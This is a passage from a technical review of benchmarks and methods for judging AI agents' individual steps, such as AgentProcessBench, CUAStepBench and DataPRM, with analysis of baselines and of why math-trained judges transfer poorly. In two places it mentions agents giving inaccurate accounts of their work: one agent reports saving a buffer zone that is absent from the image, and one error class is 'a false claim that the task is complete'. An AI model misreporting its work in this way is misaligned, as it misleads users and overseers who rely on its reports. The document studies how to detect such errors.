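- HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.
- GAIA has harder research questions, for which the agents could search the web and read local files.
- BFCL has tasks that take many tool calls over several turns.
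- tau2-Bench has simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's policy.

A step is one message from the agent, including any tool call in it. Two experts labelled each run independently, agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. They used three labels:

- **+1:** The step is correct and clearly brings the task closer to completion.
- **0:** The step is reasonable but has little or no effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
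- **−1:** The step is wrong or harmful. For example, the agent misreads a tool's output, breaks a policy, or repeats a failed action without changing anything.

The neutral label exists because agents have to explore. An agent often cannot know what a website or tool will return until it tries, so a sensible search may find nothing. With only two labels, annotators would have to count that search as either progress or a mistake. Training an agent on those labels would then either reward pointless steps or discourage exploration.

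### Errors that carry forward

After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task that the mistake does not affect.

Suppose a user asks how old the architect of a town library was when the library opened. The architect was born in 1931 and the library opened in 1968, so the answer is 37. An invented run might look like this:

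| Step | What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the architect's name and finds it | +1 |
| 2 | Opens a biography, but the page no longer exists | 0 |
| 3 | Searches for the birth year and finds both the architect (1931) and his father (1902) | +1 |
| 4 | Notes the birth year as 1902 and looks up the opening year, 1968 | −1 |
| 5 | Subtracts 1902 from 1968 | −1 |
| 6 | Answers "66" | −1 |

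The subtraction in step 5 is correct, but it uses the wrong birth year. ProcessBench labels only the first error, so a step like this gets no label. Under the rule here, step 5 is bad. If the agent had noticed in step 5 that 1902 was the father's birth year and corrected it, that step would have received +1.

The rule makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that one mistake can cause several steps to be labelled −1. In the library example, a single misreading makes half of the steps bad. In failed GAIA runs, 62.6% of the steps are labelled −1. Fan and colleagues take the high share of bad steps in failed runs as a sign that runs fail through an accumulation of mistakes, but it does not show that the agents made many separate mistakes.

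The rule also makes some weak agents look better than they are. Qwen3-4B succeeded least often of the five agents, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. According to the researchers, it tended to give up early on hard tasks, so fewer steps could be marked wrong because of an earlier error.

### Two measures of a judge

The judge reads the whole run and labels every step. Its instructions include the carry-forward rule and tell it to use only the information that the agent had at the time. Fan and colleagues then calculate two scores:

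- **StepAcc** is the share of all steps for which the judge's label matches the human one. Long runs count for more because they have more steps.
- **FirstErrAcc** is the share of runs in which the judge's first −1 falls on the same step as the annotators' first −1. If neither of them used −1, the judge also counts as right.

In the library run, a judge that missed the misreading and objected only to the final answer would match four of the six labels, for a StepAcc of 67%, and get no credit for the first error. A judge that treated the missing page as a mistake and, following the rule, labelled everything after it −1 would get the same two scores, although it placed the first error too early rather than too late.

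### The score for approving everything

A judge that always answers +1 gets a StepAcc equal to the share of steps labelled +1. Fan and colleagues do not give this baseline, but it follows from their statistics. On GAIA, the 167 failed runs average 7.8 steps, of which 27.1% are correct, and the 83 successful runs average 4.0 steps, of which 80.9% are correct. About 622 of the 1,635 steps are therefore correct, so this judge would score about 38%.

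| Tasks | Always +1 | Always −1 | Judges below "always +1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53% | 40% | 3 of 20 |
| GAIA | 38% | 52% | 4 of 20 |
| BFCL | 77% | 19% | 17 of 20 |
| tau2-Bench | 66% | 30% | 8 of 20 |
| All steps | 63% | 32% | 8 of 20 |

The calculation assumes that the published percentages are shares of all steps, not averages of each run's share. The published averages also imply about 2% more steps than the benchmark contains, so the baselines are approximate.

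On GAIA, a judge that rejected everything would score 52%, and ten of the eleven models that the researchers list as open-source score below that.

The available information is not enough to calculate the same baseline for FirstErrAcc. A judge that never answers −1 is right on every run without an error. If all the failed runs contained an error and none of the successful ones did, this judge would score 47%. Some successful runs contain errors, so its true score is probably lower. Still, a FirstErrAcc of around 40% may reflect very little skill.

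### Results for 20 general models

All 20 judges were general language models that received the same prompt. The table shows some of them, with StepAcc for each set of tasks followed by the two overall scores. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Judge | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | tau2-Bench | StepAcc, all | FirstErrAcc, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 75.8 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
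| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 70.6 | 66.6 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 71.4 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 72.3 | 70.9 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 70.0 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 59.7 | 45.9 | 70.9 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| *Always +1* | *53* | *38* | *77* | *66* | *63* | *probably below 47* |
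| Qwen3-8B | 60.4 | 39.9 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.3 | 36.6 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 42.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash with thinking is far above the baseline overall, but only about five points above it on BFCL. Of the 20 judges, only those in the table's first three rows beat the baseline on BFCL.

The two measures mostly rank the judges in the same order, with an average correlation of 0.90, but StepAcc can show a much smaller improvement than FirstErrAcc. On BFCL, thinking raised Gemini's StepAcc from 77.6 to 81.8 and its FirstErrAcc from 40.8 to 64.0.

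Every judge did worse on long runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each set, StepAcc fell by 4 to 13 points and FirstErrAcc by 11 to 22. Gemini's accuracy was relatively stable with thinking but fell a lot without it.

### Over-approval and neutral steps

Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B with thinking. Both gave +1 too often, Qwen more than Gemini. Both had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they usually mistook for good ones. The researchers' explanation is that a neutral step's value often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent does or does not use what it found. This is in some tension with the instruction to avoid hindsight, because an annotator who follows it cannot use the later steps either.

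Neutral steps are too rare to explain much of the judges' overall error. They make up about 5% of all steps, so a judge that mislabelled all of them could still reach a StepAcc of 95%. Gemini's best score is 18 points below 100%, and most of that gap must come from confusing good steps with bad ones.

Judges approve too much, yet many score below a judge that approves everything. This is possible only if they also reject good steps. GPT-5.2 with thinking scored 12 points below this baseline on BFCL, so the good steps it mislabelled must outnumber the bad and neutral steps it labelled correctly.

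The carry-forward rule probably makes this worse. BFCL runs average about ten steps, and a judge that wrongly rejects an early step may then reject every later one, getting most of the run wrong.

### Choosing among eight attempts on GAIA

The researchers also tested whether step labels help to choose the best of eight attempts at a GAIA task. Each judge labelled the steps and predicted whether the run had succeeded, and they tried four ways of using its output:

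- **Outcome:** Take the first run that the judge considers successful.
- **Count:** Take the run with the most +1 steps.
- **Share:** Take the run with the highest share of +1 steps.
- **Two-stage:** Keep the runs that the judge considers successful, then use the step labels to choose among them.

| Judge | Two-stage | Outcome | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 64.2% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 50.9% |
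| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 50.9% | 35.9% | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 47.2% | 45.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.4% | 37.7% | 47.2% | 41.5% |

A plain majority vote over the eight answers reached 49.1%, and a perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. All the percentages fit a total of 53 tasks, so one task changes a score by almost two percentage points.

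The share of good steps worked better than the count for every judge, probably because the share differs more between successful and failed runs. In the human labels for GAIA, successful runs contain about 3.2 good steps on average and failed runs about 2.1, but 81% of the steps in successful runs are good, compared with 27% in failed ones.

Adding step labels to the outcome verdict improved the results of all five judges by one to eight tasks. Fan and colleagues conclude that step labels add information the outcome verdict lacks. This is plausible, but taking the first run is a weak way to choose among several accepted runs, and a majority vote among them might have helped as well. Only DeepSeek with thinking and Gemini beat the ordinary majority vote by more than one task.

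### Why training helps less than in mathematics

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tests a way to train step judges without collecting correct labels for each step. A model analyses a solution in writing, labels each step, and then predicts whether the final result was right. The reward depends only on this prediction. The idea is that careful checking makes the prediction more accurate, so rewarding accurate predictions should also improve the checking.

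In mathematics, the method raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B with thinking from 60.3 to 85.2, using 3,200 training solutions without step labels. On AgentProcessBench, it raised the same model's FirstErrAcc only from 43.7 to 49.1.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 41.5 to 46.0, but the original study reported 46.0 for this model before any training. The gain is no larger than the difference between the two measurements of the untrained model.

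The researchers give a mathematical reason for the smaller gains. Let Z be the model's written analysis, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model has worked out before it starts writing. Let e be the share of outcomes that it predicts wrongly. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side measures how much the analysis reveals about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes anything, and h(e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate e. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew every step label.

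Suppose the outcome starts at 50–50, an uncertainty of 1 bit, and the model ends up predicting it correctly 90% of the time, so h(e) is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the step labels nearly settle whether the answer is right, so the last term is close to zero and the analysis must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. For an agent, knowing all the labels might still leave the outcome at 80–20. The last term is then 0.72 bits, which makes the right side negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the analysis contains any information about the steps.

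This can happen because agents often fail by not doing something, such as paying for the cereal or gathering enough evidence. The formula gives only a minimum, so it does not prove that the training must fail on agent runs. But it fits the results and suggests that methods that work on mathematics may need real step labels for agents.

### CUARewardBench: key actions on a desktop computer

AgentProcessBench covers only text. Computer-use agents work from screenshots, clicking and typing in ordinary software, and a judge has to see what each click did. *CUARewardBench* uses runs by seven agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome, GIMP and LibreOffice. It labels 346 "key" actions, 182 good and 164 bad.

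A key good action makes success much more likely, but an agent would be unlikely to choose it. A key bad action makes success much less likely but looks reasonable. The selection therefore favours actions that are hard to judge. The annotators mostly left out redundant actions, which do less harm and are hard to identify reliably, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the neutral label.

A judge that called every action good would be right 52.6% of the time. The next table includes results from *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, in which Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested their own method. The judges used one of two prompts. The first shows the run up to and including the action's result, and the second shows the whole run.

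| Judge | What it sees | Good actions approved | Bad actions caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Run so far | 53.8% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | Run so far | 89.0% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Run so far | 95.1% | 36.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | Run so far | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% |
| SE-WSM-7B | Whole run | 48.4% | 62.2% | 54.9% |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | Whole run | 66.1% | 67.7% | 66.9% |
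| Qwen3.6-27B | Whole run | 69.8% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5 | Whole run | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Shang and colleagues' method | Whole run | 88.5% | 73.2% | 81.2% |

The prompt mostly changes what kind of mistake a judge makes. GPT-5 approves too many steps when it sees only the run so far and becomes strict when it sees the whole run, but its accuracy changes by less than three points. The whole-run prompt also asks about redundant steps and the first error, which may be part of why GPT-5 is stricter with it.

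SE-WSM-7B is the only judge in the table trained specifically to evaluate computer-use runs, and it does little better than approving everything. Its training data came from 43 tasks, all in Chrome. As with Web-Shepherd on unfamiliar websites, training on a narrow set of agent tasks did not generalize well to others.

Shang and colleagues got the highest accuracy by dividing the run into groups of actions that serve the same subgoal. A model scores each action within its group and then scores how much the group contributed to the task. If a is the action's score and g the group's, both between 0 and 1, the final score is

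r = a × (0.1 + 0.9g)

An action with a score of 0.8 in a group with a score of 0.4 gets 0.8 × 0.46, or about 0.37. An action that scores below 0.5 counts as bad, so an agent gets little credit for carrying out a useless plan well. Judging all the actions as a single group lowered accuracy to 75.4%, and using fixed windows of five screenshots lowered it to 73.4%. The judge evidently benefits from seeing actions grouped by which ones belong together.

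To make verdicts more reliable, an earlier method accepted them only when three judges agreed. *CUARewardBench* reports that 81.7% of the resulting "good" verdicts and 85.1% of the "bad" ones were right. These figures imply that the judges agreed on only about 156 of the 346 actions, so the method gave no verdict on the other 55%.

### CUAStepBench: every step in 177 applications

Wan and colleagues labelled all 5,634 steps in 278 runs on Android, Windows, Ubuntu, macOS and the web. The runs cover 177 applications.

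In CUAStepBench, a step counts as an error only if it harms the final result or if a later step uses its wrong result. A detour that the agent recovers from counts as correct. The missing biography page in the library run would be correct by this rule, whereas it is neutral in AgentProcessBench. Partly for this reason, only about 500 steps (9%) are errors, compared with about 32% in AgentProcessBench.

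To select hard cases, the researchers ran an early version of their own judge, SeekJudge, on the candidate runs and kept those for which it was confident of neither success nor failure. This removed the runs that it judged confidently, whether rightly or wrongly, so it is unclear whether the selection helps or hurts SeekJudge compared with other judges.

The score is F1 on the erroneous steps. Flagging every step would give a precision of 9% and an F1 of about 16.

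| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flags every step* | *9%* | *100%* | *16* | |
| OS-Themis (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5 | Wan and colleagues |
| StainFlow (Qwen3.6-27B) | 11.2% | 88.7% | 20.0 | Shang and colleagues |
| CUAJudge (GPT-5-mini) | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9 | Wan and colleagues |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0 | Wan and colleagues |
| Subgoal groups (Qwen3.6-27B) | 30.9% | 57.0% | 40.1 | Shang and colleagues |
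| SeekJudge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7 | Wan and colleagues |

Shang and colleagues mark their score of 40.1 as the best result, but their comparison leaves out the 45.7 that SeekJudge had already reached with larger models. SeekJudge scored 36.3 with the same Qwen model they used, so their method seems to improve on SeekJudge for a judge of that size.

Even the best score is low in practical terms. In a set of steps with 500 errors, SeekJudge would find about 215 of them and raise about 226 false alarms. The subgoal method would find about 285 but raise more than 600.

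Some of SeekJudge's false alarms may occur because it defines errors differently from the annotators. SeekJudge sorts each step into one of nine classes, three of which count as errors: a wrong action whose result matters, a false claim that the task is complete, and a pointless repetition. A pointless repetition usually harms nothing, so it would often be correct under the annotators' rule. The class for false claims is more useful because it lets the judge mark an omission, such as the missing payment in the cereal run.

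### Using step scores to train agents

Both teams also used their judges to train agents on OSWorld tasks. In LibreOffice Impress, Wan and colleagues raised an agent's success rate from 33.6% to 38.8% by adding the average step score to the reward for the whole run. They then tried crediting each step with its own score, which step labels should make possible. Across six combinations of agent and software, the change in success rate ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points, with no consistent gain.

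Shang and colleagues did give each step its own credit. Their agent succeeded in 34.5% of tasks, compared with 30.4% for one trained only on outcomes and 31.4% for one trained with SeekJudge's step scores. Each figure is an average over three evaluations, and the standard deviation between evaluations was more than five points, so the differences may be due to chance.

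## Whether mathematical training explains the low scores

Math-trained PRMs scored close to chance on ToolPRMBench, and most did far worse outside mathematics on MR-Ben. The usual explanation, that these models have seen only mathematics, is partly right, since training on more subjects helps. But math-trained PRMs are good at choosing between computer programs, and several changes unrelated to the subject of the training data also raise scores outside mathematics. A weak base model, an unsuitable definition of a good step, or a lack of evidence about what an action did can produce the same low scores.

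### Changing the subject of the training data

Zeng and colleagues, who built VersaPRM, directly tested the effect of the training data's subject. They further trained two copies of LlamaPRM800K, which had been trained only on PRM800K, using solutions to MMLU-Pro questions. They trained one copy on at most 8,000 solutions to mathematics questions and the other on an equally large random sample from all fourteen subjects. In weighted majority voting, the copy trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and even slightly better in mathematics.

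Both copies had already trained on PRM800K, so the mathematics copy mostly got more data of the same kind. The result suggests that varied data helps more than additional mathematics at that point. It does not suggest that mathematics does harm, and another of the team's comparisons suggests that it does none. A version that skipped PRM800K and started from the general Llama model did about as well as VersaPRM outside mathematics and worse in mathematics.

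The strongest evidence against the usual explanation comes from programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming, both from the general model Qwen2.5-72B. Each PRM chose the program it rated best from several. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over four programming benchmarks. Choosing at random would score the same as generating only one program.

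| Programs written by | Single program | Majority vote | PRM trained on mathematics | PRM trained on programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematical PRM won eight of the twelve comparisons, tied two and lost two. It should have lost nearly all of them if PRMs could judge only the subject they were trained on.

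The comparison has some weaknesses. Programming is closer to mathematics than law or web browsing is, and the test concerns whole programs, not steps. The programming PRM may also have had worse labels, because they came from language models, while the mathematical data included human labels.

Label quality could matter more than subject. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that training on mathematics improved a model's choices between programs, while training on programming helped little with mathematics. The paper attributes this to unit tests giving noisier labels than mathematical answers do. A short set of tests can pass a buggy program, or fail a sound one because of its formatting.

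### Size and general knowledge

The mathematical judges score about the same on ToolPRMBench as general models of their size. They have about 7 billion parameters and averaged between 50.8 and 52.8. Li and colleagues report 53.7 for Qwen3-8B and 44.8 for Llama-3-8B, both general models. Math-Shepherd's PRM is built on Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, so it might have scored near 50 whatever its training data.

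Larger models did better, but size was not the only factor. Accuracy rose from 43.9 for Qwen3-1.7B to 63.0 for Qwen3-14B, yet Llama-3-70B reached only 53.6. A small model can also do well with suitable training, as ToolPRM-GRPO scored 78.6 with only 4 billion parameters.

A base model's general knowledge may matter as well. Zeng and colleagues trained another version of VersaPRM on the same multi-subject data, but started from a PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It did worse than the version built on Llama. They think the Qwen model is so specialized in mathematics that it lacks the knowledge to make full use of the data from other subjects. This is plausible, but the two base models also differ in other ways.

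### What counts as a good step

A PRM may also judge agents' steps poorly because it has learned the wrong standard. Errors in a mathematical solution should usually be avoided, but an agent often has to try something and see it fail to learn how its environment works.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found two kinds of misjudgment when they applied existing PRMs to data-analysis agents, which write and run code to answer questions about files:

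- **Silent errors:** The code runs, but the result is wrong. In one case, the agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre buffer zone around proposed roads on a deforestation map and saved the image. The zone was missing from the image, and the PRM approved the step.
- **Useful failures:** The agent guesses the name of a data column, gets an error message, and can then correct itself. The PRMs often gave such steps low scores, even in runs that ended with the right answer.

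More training text about data analysis would not fully solve the first problem. A judge that receives only the code and the message "successfully saved" cannot determine what the image looks like. When Qiu and colleagues prompted a general Qwen model to act as the judge, it made better choices if it could run its own code to check the results.

The researchers then trained DataPRM, a judge for this kind of work. It can run code and query images and documents, and it gives correctable errors a score of 0.5 instead of 0. The next table shows its results on DABStep, a set of 450 data-analysis tasks. Each judge picked one run from 4, 8 or 16 attempts by a large Qwen model. The random-choice score is calculated from the improvement the researchers report for DataPRM.

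| Judge | 4 runs | 8 runs | 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.6% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6% | 26.9% | 24.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.6% | 31.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM-32B | 32.7% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted as a judge | 33.1% | 35.3% | 36.9% |
| DataPRM (4B) | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

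Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did worse than a random choice when it had 16 runs to choose from. A judge without any information would score the same however many runs it saw, so this PRM's preferences must have been misleading. On the hard tasks, its accuracy fell from 20.9% with 4 runs to 14.6% with 16. A preference for runs without error messages could cause this drop, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a run with an error that produced no message.

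The 72-billion-parameter version was no better than chance, so a tenfold increase in size did not solve the problem. GenPRM, which was also trained on mathematics but writes an analysis before each verdict, scored above chance at less than half that size. How a PRM reaches its verdict therefore seems to matter, as well as the subject it was trained on.

However, the researchers' ablation only modestly supports their explanation. A version of DataPRM without code execution or the middle score reached 38.9% with 16 runs. Adding code execution raised this to 39.8%, and adding the middle score raised it to 40.9%. Together, the two features account for nine of the 450 tasks. Most of DataPRM's lead over the mathematical PRMs must come from something else, such as its training data, its base model or its written analysis.

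### Promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that correctness is the wrong standard for agents altogether. If an agent clicks the wrong button on a website, it can usually press "back", so the mistake may cost almost nothing. Conversely, an agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in. They propose two other measures:

promise = probability that the agent will succeed after this action

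progress = promise of this action − promise of the previous action

Suppose the agent's chance of posting the comment is 50% after its latest action. If opening the login page raises it to 70%, that action has a promise of 0.7 and a progress of +0.2. If the agent instead opens an advertisement, its chance might fall to 45% and return to 50% when it goes back. The progress would be −0.05 for opening the advertisement and +0.05 for going back.

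AgentPRM is trained to predict promise, with a second term in its training objective that penalizes errors in progress, the change in promise from one action to the next. The second term requires no new information, because a judge that predicted every promise correctly would also get every change right. Instead, it changes which mistakes are penalized most in training. Rating every action in a run 0.1 too high leaves the changes intact, but rating one action too high and the next too low distorts them.

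The researchers compared AgentPRM with a judge that predicts only promise. Both guided a 3-billion-parameter agent through a search that kept eight partial runs and tried eight continuations of each. AgentPRM raised the success rate from 54.5% to 76.0% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 44.3% to 56.7% on TextCraft, a crafting game. On BabyAI, where the agent moves around a grid, the average reward hardly changed (89.1 to 89.8). Results also fell when the researchers removed the progress term from AgentPRM.

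This comparison is evidence that progress is worth measuring. It does not explain why mathematical PRMs fail, because every judge in it was trained on agent runs. AgentPRM also beat the promise-only judge on grade-school mathematics, by 73.4% to 71.2%, so the benefit of measuring progress is not limited to agent tasks.

Many math-trained PRMs already learn something close to promise, because Monte Carlo labels measure whether a solution can still reach the right answer, not whether the latest step is correct. Math-Shepherd's PRM is trained on such labels but does not transfer well to agents, which suggests that the difference between promise and correctness is not the main obstacle.

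Xi and colleagues also applied Math-Shepherd's labelling method to agent runs. The resulting PRM guided the same agent to a success rate of 70.5% on WebShop. The method therefore works for agents when it is applied to agent data, which is some of the best evidence that the training domain matters.

In written subjects, the definition of a good step can make a large difference. The PRM in *ContextPRM* has the same starting model and solutions as VersaPRM, so its larger gains outside mathematics must come from its labels and inputs, which focus on whether each step follows from the one before. Under the new labels, 24.7% of the solutions that VersaPRM's labels had marked as fully correct contain an error. Changing only the labels or only the inputs gained just half a point or so over VersaPRM, so the improvement depended on combining them.

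A version of ContextPRM trained on a single non-mathematical subject also beat VersaPRM, which was trained on all fourteen subjects. This is somewhat at odds with Zeng and colleagues' ablation, in which training on a mixed sample beat training on a single subject, though their single subject was mathematics. A judge that checks how steps connect may need less variety in its training subjects than one that checks facts.

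### Unfamiliar input

In a tool-use item, the judge receives function descriptions, structured calls and tool outputs instead of the short question and few paragraphs of reasoning in a mathematical item. A PRM could miss a mistake in this format even if it would catch the same mistake in ordinary prose.

The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests that format is only part of the problem. Zeng and colleagues' mathematics-only copy was trained on MMLU-Pro's format and still did worse than the copy trained on mixed subjects. Chen and colleagues' mathematical PRM ranked programs well, even though programs look unlike algebra. Its base model was much larger than those of the PRMs tested on ToolPRMBench, which may have helped it handle unfamiliar text.

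### Training on planning problems

Pisano and Navigli raised scores outside mathematics without using any text from the subjects in the test. They generated planning problems, such as stacking blocks, running an elevator and solving the Tower of Hanoi. A program can label every action in these problems because it knows the rules and can compute the best plan:

| Score | Kind of action | Example |
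|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rules forbid it | Placing a large disc on a smaller one |
| 0.25 | It makes the goal unreachable | Pushing a box into a corner it cannot leave |
| 0.5 | The agent will have to return to an earlier state | Taking the elevator to a floor where nobody is waiting |
| 0.75 | It is allowed, but not part of any shortest plan | Taking a longer route |
| 1 | It belongs to a shortest plan | Moving the right disc to the right peg |

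The dataset, PDDL2PRM, has 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in eleven settings. Fixed templates turn each action into a sentence. Pisano and Navigli trained PRMs on existing mathematical data, with and without the planning problems, and tested whether they could find the first error in MR-Ben's solutions. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on the planning problems alone. The table gives F1 scores, with an average for biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

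| PRM | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, with planning | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PRM800K labels | 39.3 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, PRM800K labels | 47.5 | 53.6 | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd labels | 25.8 | 43.2 | 4.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 28.2 | 31.8 |

The Llama PRM's score in medicine rose from 24.0 to 35.5, although planning problems contain no medical facts. Missing knowledge therefore cannot be the only reason for the low scores. Pisano and Navigli suggest that planning teaches a PRM to check whether a step is allowed under the stated conditions. They found that the retrained PRMs were better at noticing invalid assumptions and unjustified constraints in a sample of 100 cases. This skill should also help with tool calls, where a command may work only in the right directory, but they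 did not test their PRMs on agents.

The planning data raised the scores in mathematics too, so the gap between mathematics and the other subjects often remained. For the Qwen PRM with PRM800K labels, the gap was 19.9 points before and 20.1 after. For the Llama PRM, it narrowed from 13.4 to 8.7.

The gains may also have causes other than the change of subject. The planning problems were added to the mathematical data, so those PRMs were trained on many more steps in total, and no comparison model was trained on the same amount of extra mathematics. The PRM with Math-Shepherd labels had accepted nearly every solution before the planning problems were added, so some of its gain may come simply from rejecting more often.

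Changing only the training method had an effect of similar size. The PRM from the original ProcessBench study was trained to classify PRM800K's steps as right or wrong, with neutral steps counted as right. Pisano and Navigli used the same data and base model but kept the neutral label and trained the PRM to predict a number. The average score outside mathematics rose from 21.4 to 27.6, while the mathematics score stayed almost the same (47.7 and 47.5). A lack of training data from other subjects therefore does not explain a large part of the original PRM's weakness in those subjects.

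### Reinforcement learning and unseen tools

In ToolPRMBench, too, the training method mattered more than the subject. All three ToolPRM judges were trained on the same tool-use items, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning improved on unfamiliar tools. Li and colleagues report that accuracy on those tools, relative to the untrained model, changed by −20.4% for ToolPRM-Base, −13.6% for ToolPRM-CoT and +21.8% for ToolPRM-GRPO.

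Nearly all of ToolPRM-Base's loss came from GTA, where it scored well below chance. It had probably learned a shortcut that worked for familiar tools but led it to prefer the wrong action on GTA. A judge can therefore fail on new tools even when all its training was on tool use, so the categories "mathematics" and "agents" are too broad to predict transfer.

Reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for choosing correctly, whatever explanation it wrote, which may have discouraged it from imitating surface features of the examples. The 23-point difference between ToolPRM-CoT and ToolPRM-GRPO on the 204 items with unfamiliar tools is too large to be sampling error, though each method had only one reported training run. In the WebArbiter experiments, however, reinforcement learning alone improved a web judge on familiar sites but made it worse on others.

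### An experiment to separate the explanations

To isolate the effect of the training domain, researchers would have to train two judges from the same base model, one on labelled steps from mathematics and the other on the same number of labelled steps from agent runs. Both judges would then label agents' steps on tasks that neither judge had seen. Chen and colleagues came closest to this design, but they compared mathematics with programming, and their test had judges choose between whole programs rather than label individual steps.

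The labels would need the same meaning in both sets. Monte Carlo estimation could provide this, with the same number of continuations per step, if the agents worked in simulated environments that can restart from any point. The share of bad steps and the length of the runs should also match. A few additional versions would test the other explanations:

| Possible cause | Additional test | Result that would support it |
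|---|---|---|
| Training domain | None | The judge trained on agents wins with both weak and strong base models |
| Weak base model | Repeat with larger and newer base models | Both judges improve, and the gap between them closes |
| Meaning of a good step | Label the same mathematical steps for correctness and for promise | The judge with promise labels does better on agents |
| Input format | Rewrite the agents' runs as numbered steps in plain prose | The mathematical judge improves more than the other |

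AgentProcessBench would be a suitable test because it has human labels for every step in 1,000 runs. ToolPRMBench has only 445 test items, so a difference between two judges scoring near 50% would have to be at least about seven points to be detected reliably. The comparison should use a measure that does not depend on a threshold, such as AUROC, because a poor threshold has made several PRMs look worse than they are.

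A smaller version would need little new work because Xi and colleagues have already trained PRMs on grade-school mathematics and on three agent tasks, with the same method and the same base models. They tested each PRM only on the kind of task it was trained on. Using the mathematical PRM to guide the WebShop agent would show how much of the gain remains when the domain changes.

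## How reliable the benchmark labels are

When a judge disagrees with a label, either may be wrong. Faults in benchmarks can be common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, are broken. The step-judge benchmark teams also checked their labels, but mostly on small samples and in ways that are hard to compare. On ProcessBench and AgentProcessBench, the best judges seem to match the labels about as often as a single human annotator does, so further gains will be hard to interpret. On AgentRewardBench, faulty labels probably explain only a minority of the cases where the best judge accepted a run labeled as failed.

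### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to check labels is to have two people label the same items independently and measure raw agreement, the share of items to which they give the same label. For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues had a second expert judge whether GPT-4o's runs on WebArena had succeeded, and the two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. About 42% of these runs succeeded. If two people each called a random 42% of the runs successful, both would say "success" for 18% of the runs (0.42 × 0.42) and "failure" for 34% (0.58 × 0.58). They would therefore agree on about 51%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

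kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.893 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513), or about 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. The experts found side effects in only about 6.5% of the runs. Two people who each flagged a random 6.5% would agree on 88% of the runs, so a raw agreement of 89.3% would give a kappa of just 0.12. Lù and colleagues report agreement only for success, so unreliable labels could partly explain the judges' low precision on side effects.

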